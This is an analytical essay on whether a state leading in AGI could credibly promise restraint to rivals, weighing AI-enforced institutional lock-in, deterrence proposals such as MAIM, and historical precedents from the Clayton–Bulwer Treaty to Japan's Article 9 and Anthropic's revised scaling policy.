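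Their argument has three parts: preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. They list past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AGI might remove some of these. Software doesn't die, and its owners can keep exact copies and compare them for changes. An institution staffed by such systems wouldn't have to pass its purpose on to a new generation that might misunderstand or reject it. If this reduced the risk in the earlier example from 10 percent per government to 0.1 percent, the aim would have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving five governments.

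Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what would be technically possible, and discuss separately whether such institutions would be good and how likely they are. Their claim concerns more advanced technology than the near-term measures Patell and Guest describe, so doubts about controlling today's models don't refute it.

AI capable of holding a state's aims fixed would probably arrive with the windfall or after it, when even a well-meaning state would be increasingly tempted to choose wider aims. Today's government could promise to use the technology for restraint, but the government in office at the time would decide. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, points out that the first project to build AGI would have to choose what constitution to give it. By default, the project's governing board would have final authority, including the power to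 change that constitution, so a rule inside the model would bind its users but not the people who controlled it.

A state could also lock in the wrong aims. If a well-meaning European empire could have fixed its foreign policy permanently in 1900, it might have chosen to govern its colonies for ever, believing this was for their benefit. Even a seemingly safer rule, such as permanent respect for sovereignty, could prevent a state from intervening to stop a genocide or challenging an unjust border. Patell and Guest warn that technology for locking in sovereignty could equally lock in malicious principles. The technology would also conflict with a common safety requirement that people should be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be mistaken.

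Forethought prefers temporary arrangements. It suggests that the countries behind the first AGI project should bind themselves to renegotiate its governance after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. People would then make the lasting decisions after more thought and with better advice.

A commitment with an expiry date could still be useful, because rivals may need only temporary protection. They might catch up in AI or develop better defences within a decade. A ban on attacking other states that lasted until then would carry much less risk of locking in a mistake than a permanent statement of national aims. But it would not reassure rivals if they expected the leader to be just as far ahead when it ended.

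### Reassurance without fixed aims

Locking in a government's aims and reassuring its rivals are separate tasks. A state skilled at deception could persuade other countries that it will never attack, and then attack them. A state could also build perfect safeguards in secret, but its rivals would be just as frightened as before.

Patell and Guest mainly want to reassure rivals. Their aim is to prevent a war that would harm the United States, and they present restraint as in its own interest. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a later president wants to dominate the world, as long as rivals believe something will prevent it. Karl Mueller similarly argues in RAND's collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI's capabilities, whether or not they are right.

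This leaves small countries in a weak position. The United States has a strong reason to reassure China, which could attack its data centres, but much less reason to reassure a country that couldn't stop it. Patell and Guest's promise might therefore cover the great powers first, although past expansion has usually come at the expense of weaker states. A government that wanted to fix its aims would have to extend the promise to countries that couldn't threaten it, even though it would gain less in return.

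### Keeping rivals strong enough to object

Other states could try to keep anyone from gaining overwhelming power, instead of trusting one state with it. This approach doesn't depend on the leader's motives. In the earlier formula, aims = min(W, C), it limits C, what the leader can do, and leaves W, what the leader wants, unchanged.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes one version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by quietly corrupting the training of its models and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since every leading state would expect this response, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and enough openness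 for rivals to see what is happening inside them.

Governments have considered such attacks before. The United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it.

In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr argues that MAIM would make war more likely. He doesn't find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point in AI development at which to carry it out. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and have a strong incentive to strike on weak evidence. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by relying on readiness to attack first rather than on the ability to retaliate.

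His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual promises not to attack AI projects with good intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger defences for infrastructure and society. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

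These strategies depend much less on trust than a promise of restraint does. A country that can survive an attack and answer it doesn't need to know who will win the next American election. But both are advice to the United States about protecting itself, and they limit American aims only if other countries become resilient too. Mazarr also assumes that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that nobody gets a single chance at dominance. If he is wrong, a rival could fall decisively behind before its defences were ready.

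The leader could instead help to preserve the balance of power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since this can save it from a preventive attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes compensated the others for the same reason. An AI leader might share its models or computing power with rivals, or refrain from building certain systems. Handing over a model would be one of the few concessions that a later government couldn't reverse. But sharing would also shrink the windfall and put dangerous technology in more hands, and a leader that believed its own intentions were good might see little reason to accept this.

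A leading state may find it easier to share control than to give technology to an adversary. Forethought tentatively favours an AGI project run by a coalition of democracies with fixed shares of the vote, partly so that the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. Suppose three members each had a 41 percent chance of dropping restraint, as in the earlier example, and all three had to agree before the project could attack anyone. If their politics were unrelated, the chance of all three dropping it would be about 7 percent. In practice it would be higher, because the same prospect of dominance would tempt them all at once.

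The coalition could be worse than a single leader for the countries outside it. Its members would have more combined military power and might control the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so outsiders would have little to threaten or withhold. Forethought therefore recommends giving those countries major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The coalition would find it just as hard as a single state would to make those assurances believable.

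## How earlier promises of restraint fared as power grew

In an 1850 treaty with Britain, the United States promised never to take sole control of a canal across Central America. Britain released it from that promise in 1901. By 1904 the United States held a strip of Panama ten miles wide and was digging a canal there, without having broken its promise. Few historical cases are closer to what rivals might ask of a leader in AI, because a rising state agreed to a precise limit on its aims and then outgrew the country to which it had made the promise.

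### A canal that neither side would control

President Zachary Taylor's *Proclamation—Convention Between the United States of America and Her Britannic Majesty* published the terms of the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty in July 1850. In Article I, the two governments promised never to obtain "exclusive control" over the planned canal, fortify it, or occupy, colonise or exercise dominion over any part of Central America. They also promised not to get around these limits through alliances or protectorates. The promise had no end date. Either side could stop protecting the finished canal on six months' notice if its operators charged unfair tolls, but the treaty provided no similar way to withdraw from Article I. It named no court, arbitrator or penalty, so enforcement depended on what Britain was willing and able to do.

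The promise was easy for the United States to keep at first, since the country was busy settling its own west. By 1880 President Rutherford Hayes was calling for a canal under American control, and in 1884 President Chester Arthur's government signed a treaty with Nicaragua that would have violated its treaty with Britain. The Senate did not approve the new treaty by the necessary two-thirds vote, and President Grover Cleveland withdrew it, so the domestic friction that had frustrated Seward also helped the United States keep its promise.

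The war with Spain in 1898 made a canal much more valuable. The battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco around South America to the Caribbean, and Americans saw that their navy was split between two oceans, with neither half able to reach the other easily. In February 1900, Secretary of State John Hay and the British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, signed a new treaty that let the United States build and manage a canal by itself but still barred it from fortifying the canal.

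According to the U.S. Senate's *Interoceanic Canal* (1902), a collection of the treaties and votes, senators voted 65 to 17 that most of the neutrality rules would not apply to any measure the United States thought necessary for its own defence. They also declared the 1850 treaty superseded and struck out an article inviting other powers to join, then approved the altered text by 55 to 18. But they voted 45 to 25 against an amendment to protect America's freedom to acquire the canal's territory outright.

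Britain refused the altered treaty. Its foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, doubted that the changes would do much practical harm, and objected mainly to the Americans cancelling an agreement without asking the other party. Britain was fighting the Boers in South Africa, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had already warned Queen Victoria that the Americans might abandon the old treaty if Britain refused any revision. When Hay returned with a politer proposal in 1901, Lansdowne advised the cabinet that the ban on fortifications had been of no practical value. The final treaty, signed that November, left the ban out.

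*Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere*, a thesis on Anglo-American relations from 1895 to 1905, concludes that Britain was overextended and had no choice but to yield. Lansdowne's refusal of the first version suggests that Britain had a little choice, enough to insist on a negotiation but not to keep the old limits. Britain then gave up much of its remaining ability to enforce anything in the region. According to the historian Warren Kneer, a fleet reorganisation in 1904–05 cut Britain's naval presence there by more than even the Foreign and Colonial Offices wanted.

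The treaty lasted 51 years, but only about three of those came after the *Oregon*'s voyage. The long record of compliance was therefore a poor guide to what would happen once keeping the promise meant giving up more, which is an example of the power shift problem.

The United States did better at keeping a narrower promise in the new treaty, to charge equal tolls to ships of all nations that observed the treaty's rules. In 1900 the Senate had voted down, by 43 to 27, an amendment allowing lower charges for American coastal shipping. Congress granted those ships an exemption in 1912, and Britain protested. President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914, although Britain was in no position to force him. Equal tolls cost the United States some money, whereas sharing control of the canal would have affected its naval strategy.

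Colombia, which was much weaker than Britain, got worse treatment. The United States had guaranteed Colombia's sovereignty over the isthmus of Panama in an 1846 treaty. When Colombia's congress rejected the American terms for a canal in 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt sent warships to support Panama's independence, according to the U.S. State Department's *Building the Panama Canal, 1903–1914*. Panama then granted the United States the canal strip for $10 million and $250,000 a year. Colombia eventually received $25 million in compensation under a treaty the Senate approved in 1921, but a payment that late and that small would not have deterred the United States in 1903.

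### Cuba and the islands Congress left out

The American promise about Cuba lost much of its force within three years. In April 1898, as Congress prepared to authorise war with Spain, some members feared that the United States would annex the island instead of freeing it, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado therefore proposed a disclaimer. *The Teller Amendment, 1898* reproduces the text, in which the United States renounces any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over Cuba "except for the pacification thereof", and promises to leave the government to the Cuban people afterwards.

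Congress had bound itself, and a later Congress could reverse the promise. Cuba could not enforce it, since American troops occupied the island after Spain left. The United States also decided when pacification was complete.

The disclaimer covered only "said Island", Cuba. Within months the United States had defeated Spain in the Pacific as well as the Caribbean, and it took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in the *Treaty of Peace with Spain, 1898*. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Spanish-American War, 1898*, it paid $20 million for the Philippines and also annexed Hawaii during the war. Congress had not foreseen in April what the country would be able to take by December, so its promise did not cover most of the territory the country acquired.

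President McKinley feared the political cost of annexing Cuba and asked his advisers for an alternative, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Platt Amendment*. Congress supplied one in 1901 with the Platt Amendment, a rider to an army spending bill that set eight conditions for ending the occupation. Cuba had to limit its debts and treaties, provide land for American naval stations, and accept an American right to intervene to preserve its independence and an adequate government. The text in the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* presents these conditions as fulfilling the 1898 resolution. Cuban delegates tried several times to reject or soften the terms, but they accepted them by 16 votes to 11 after the United States offered access to its sugar market and refused to leave without an agreement.

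The State Department's history, *The United States, Cuba, and the Platt Amendment, 1901*, concludes that McKinley's administration could shape Cuban affairs in this way "without violating the Teller Amendment". The United States did keep the amendment's promise not to annex Cuba, but the text also renounced control, which makes the conclusion hard to accept. The United States later intervened in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. It gave up most of the Platt terms in 1934 but kept its base at Guantánamo Bay.

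Still, the promise probably had some effect. Cuba became formally independent in 1902. Congress made no such pledge about Puerto Rico, which Spain lost in the same treaty and which remains American territory. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cuba also had a large rebel army that would have fought annexation. Teller's amendment appears to have made annexation, the most visible form of control, politically difficult, and American leaders found an easier way to control Cuba.

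### Japan's constitution and its interpreters

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution is broader than either American promise. In it the Japanese people "forever renounce war", and its second paragraph forbids land, sea and air forces. The American occupation shaped the text, but since 1952 the article has bound an independent country. Amending it requires two thirds of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum, and no amendment has ever passed.

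Japanese governments have changed what Article 9 of the constitution permits by reinterpreting it rather than amending it. Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954 on the theory that a country may keep the minimum force needed to defend itself. From the mid-1950s, it ruled out collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to help an ally under attack. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government reversed that on 1 July 2014 by cabinet decision, without a referendum. *Japan's Security Policy*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the legislation that followed allows Japan to use force in response to an attack on a close partner only if the attack threatens Japan's own survival, no other means are available, and the force is the minimum necessary.

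The courts had long avoided ruling on defence policy of this kind, so day-to-day enforcement fell to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's own legal office. In 2013 Abe appointed an outsider who favoured reinterpretation as its head. Because the government could choose who interpreted its promise, it had a good deal of control over what the promise meant.

Abe's coalition partner was a stronger check. Komeito (2015), a party with pacifist roots, claims credit for his decision not to permit force purely for another country's defence. It has reasons to exaggerate its influence, but the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research also describes opposition within Komeito as one reason the cabinet's text didn't highlight collective self-defence. In the *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (2014), the government still promised to keep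 a defence-oriented policy and not to become a military power that threatens others. But in *Japan's Strategic Trajectory and Collective Self-Defence*, the political scientist Christopher Hughes calls the domestic constraints "hollow" and considers it increasingly likely that Japan will use force to help the United States.

Komeito left the coalition in October 2025. A month later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could count as a threat to Japan's survival. She was describing how she might apply the 2014 rules, not changing them again, but her statement shows how much discretion the conditions give whoever is in office.

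Japan's large reinterpretation of its promise came when it was losing power relative to a stronger neighbour, rather than when its own power was growing, as defensive realists would expect. Its economy was the world's second largest from the late 1960s until China overtook it in 2010, and for most of that time it spent only about 1 percent of national income on defence. For decades an American guarantee had also made it unnecessary for Japan to fight for its allies, so the promise was easy to keep until the region became more dangerous.

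### Two promises that lasted

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He added toxins three months later, and by 1973 the armed forces had destroyed their stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, turned the policy into a treaty but provided no inspectors.

Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons survived the years after the Soviet collapse, when the United States was stronger relative to its rivals than at any time since the 1940s. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains much of the reason. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use, since their effects were slow and hard to predict and the country already had nuclear weapons. They also worried that an American programme would teach poorer states how to make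 a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Giving up the weapons therefore served American interests even if no other country did the same.

The Soviet Union joined the same convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its leaders evidently valued the weapons more. American compliance was also imperfect. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The breach was small, but it went unnoticed for five years even though the president wanted the promise kept.

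Germany's renunciation had much more outside support. In September 1990 the two German governments signed a treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France that settled the terms of unification. In it they reaffirmed that they would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and agreed to limit the united country's forces to 370,000. International inspectors already monitored German nuclear material under other agreements. A German bomb would have alarmed every neighbour at once and gained Germany little, because American nuclear weapons already protected the country.

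Unification made Germany the most populous state in Europe west of Russia, with the largest economy, and it still kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. That promise has been under more strain since 2025, as Germans have begun to doubt the American guarantee. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor that year, responded by seeking talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear protection, and did not propose a German weapon. The legal text is the same as in 1990, but keeping the promise would leave Germany more vulnerable if the United States withdrew its protection.

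### Ikenberry's argument about American power after 1945

The political scientist John Ikenberry has made the best-known case that a dominant state can bind itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winner of a great war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, the winner gives up some freedom to use its power and offers weaker states some protection against domination and abandonment. In exchange, they agree to rules that will keep favouring the winner after its lead has shrunk.

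Weaker states' consent depends on whether they believe the winner will restrain itself. Ikenberry thinks the United States made its restraint believable after 1945 partly because its government was open, so allies could see how it made decisions and lobby to change them. Institutions such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund then became harder to leave as governments, armies and companies organised themselves around them. He takes the survival of these institutions after the Soviet collapse as evidence for his view, because the United States kept NATO and stood by its partners even though the threat had gone and American power had risen.

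His critics reply that the United States bound itself only where it wanted to. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the IMF. In *Powerplay* (2010), Victor Cha explains that the United States preferred separate alliances in East Asia because they gave it more control over each ally than a larger group would have. In Latin America, it helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, it rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller also doubts that institutions could have restrained a state so powerful.

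These examples fit a limited version of Ikenberry's argument, in which the restraints were real for rich allies whose cooperation the United States needed and weak for everyone else. 1945 is also a poor guide to an AI windfall because the timing differs. The winning state in Ikenberry's argument expects its lead to shrink, so it wants rules that will outlast that lead. A state at the start of an AI boom would expect its lead to grow, so it could hope to get a better bargain by waiting.

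Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested the bonds severely. President Trump began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. That month he ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies. His tariffs went far beyond the limits the United States had accepted in trade agreements, and the World Trade Organization could not issue a final ruling against them because Washington had blocked appointments to its appeals body for years. In January 2026 he threatened European allies with tariffs to obtain Greenland, the territory of a NATO member, but withdrew the threat within days.

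NATO's formal commitments proved more durable. Trump and the other leaders reaffirmed the pledge of mutual defence at the alliance's June 2025 summit. A law passed in December 2023 bars a president from leaving the alliance without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But it can't make a president defend an ally, and a guarantee loses much of its value once other governments doubt it. On trade, the most effective restraint came from the Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2026 that the emergency powers law behind many of the tariffs didn't authorise them. The administration then turned to other statutes.

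In 2025 a new president with different aims inherited old promises, but American power had not suddenly risen. This makes it a clearer case of the type shift problem than of the power shift problem. Organisations that a president could leave with a letter were the easiest to abandon. The president had less freedom where leaving required Congress or where domestic courts had jurisdiction. Ikenberry's institutions may therefore have restrained the United States most when they were also part of its own law.

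### A company's promise to pause

Anthropic recently weakened a promise of restraint about AI itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the promise, judged its own compliance and could revise the text, so outsiders had little to enforce. But firms are imperfect evidence about states. A company can lose its customers and investors to a rival within months, while a great power that slows down usually survives. A government could also impose the same rule on a company and all its competitors, which no authority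 can do for states. And Anthropic had promised to limit its own development, not its treatment of anyone weaker. The revision shows that competition can make a voluntary promise hard to keep even before the company that made it has a secure lead.

### What the durable promises had in common

| Promise | Precision | Outside enforcement | Gain from breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusive control of a canal, 1850 | High | Britain, while it was strong in the region | Low at first, high after 1898 | Britain gave it up in 1901 |
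| No control of Cuba, 1898 | High on place, low on "pacification" | None | High | No annexation, but decades of intervention |
| Article 9, 1947 | Broad words, disputed meaning | Little after 1952 | Low under American protection, then rising | Text unchanged, meaning loosened |
| No biological weapons, 1969 | High | No inspectors | Low | Held, with a minor breach |
| No German nuclear weapons, 1990 | High | Inspectors, neighbours and allies | Low under American protection | Held |
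| American institutions after 1945 | Varies | Allies' cooperation | Varies | Held unevenly, weaker since 2025 |

Whether a state keeps a promise seems to depend most on how much it would gain by breaking it. The United States kept its renunciation of biological weapons with almost no outside enforcement, while Britain's treaty rights did not preserve a limit on the canal that the American navy had come to dislike. In both cases, there is evidence of the gain apart from whether the United States kept its word, so the comparison is not circular. Nixon's advisers doubted the weapons' value before he gave them up, and the *Oregon*'s voyage raised the value of a canal before the United States demanded new terms.

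A precise promise makes a breach easier for outsiders to recognise, but it can also make it easier for a government to see what it is still free to do. Annexing Cuba would have been an obvious breach of the promise not to annex it, and it didn't happen, but that promise did not cover the Philippines. A broad promise such as Article 9 avoids that gap, though someone then has to decide what it means. For a promise about AI, a ban on attacking another state's nuclear forces would be easier to check than a promise not to seek dominance, but it would not cover bases, trade terms or sabotage.

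The durable promises may also have lasted because they required little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties partly because most treaties require only small departures from what the states would have done anyway. A leader in AI would be promising to give up something that could become extremely valuable, which none of the promises that clearly held required.

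These cases can't show how often promises of restraint survive. Even if these six cases were a random sample and three of the promises had held, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 88 percent. The sample isn't random, because historians write more about promises that ended in a quarrel than about those that states quietly kept. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether the promises in Cuba and Article 9 were kept. An estimate would need a list of promises that states made before they grew stronger, including the obscure ones, compiled without knowing how each turned out.
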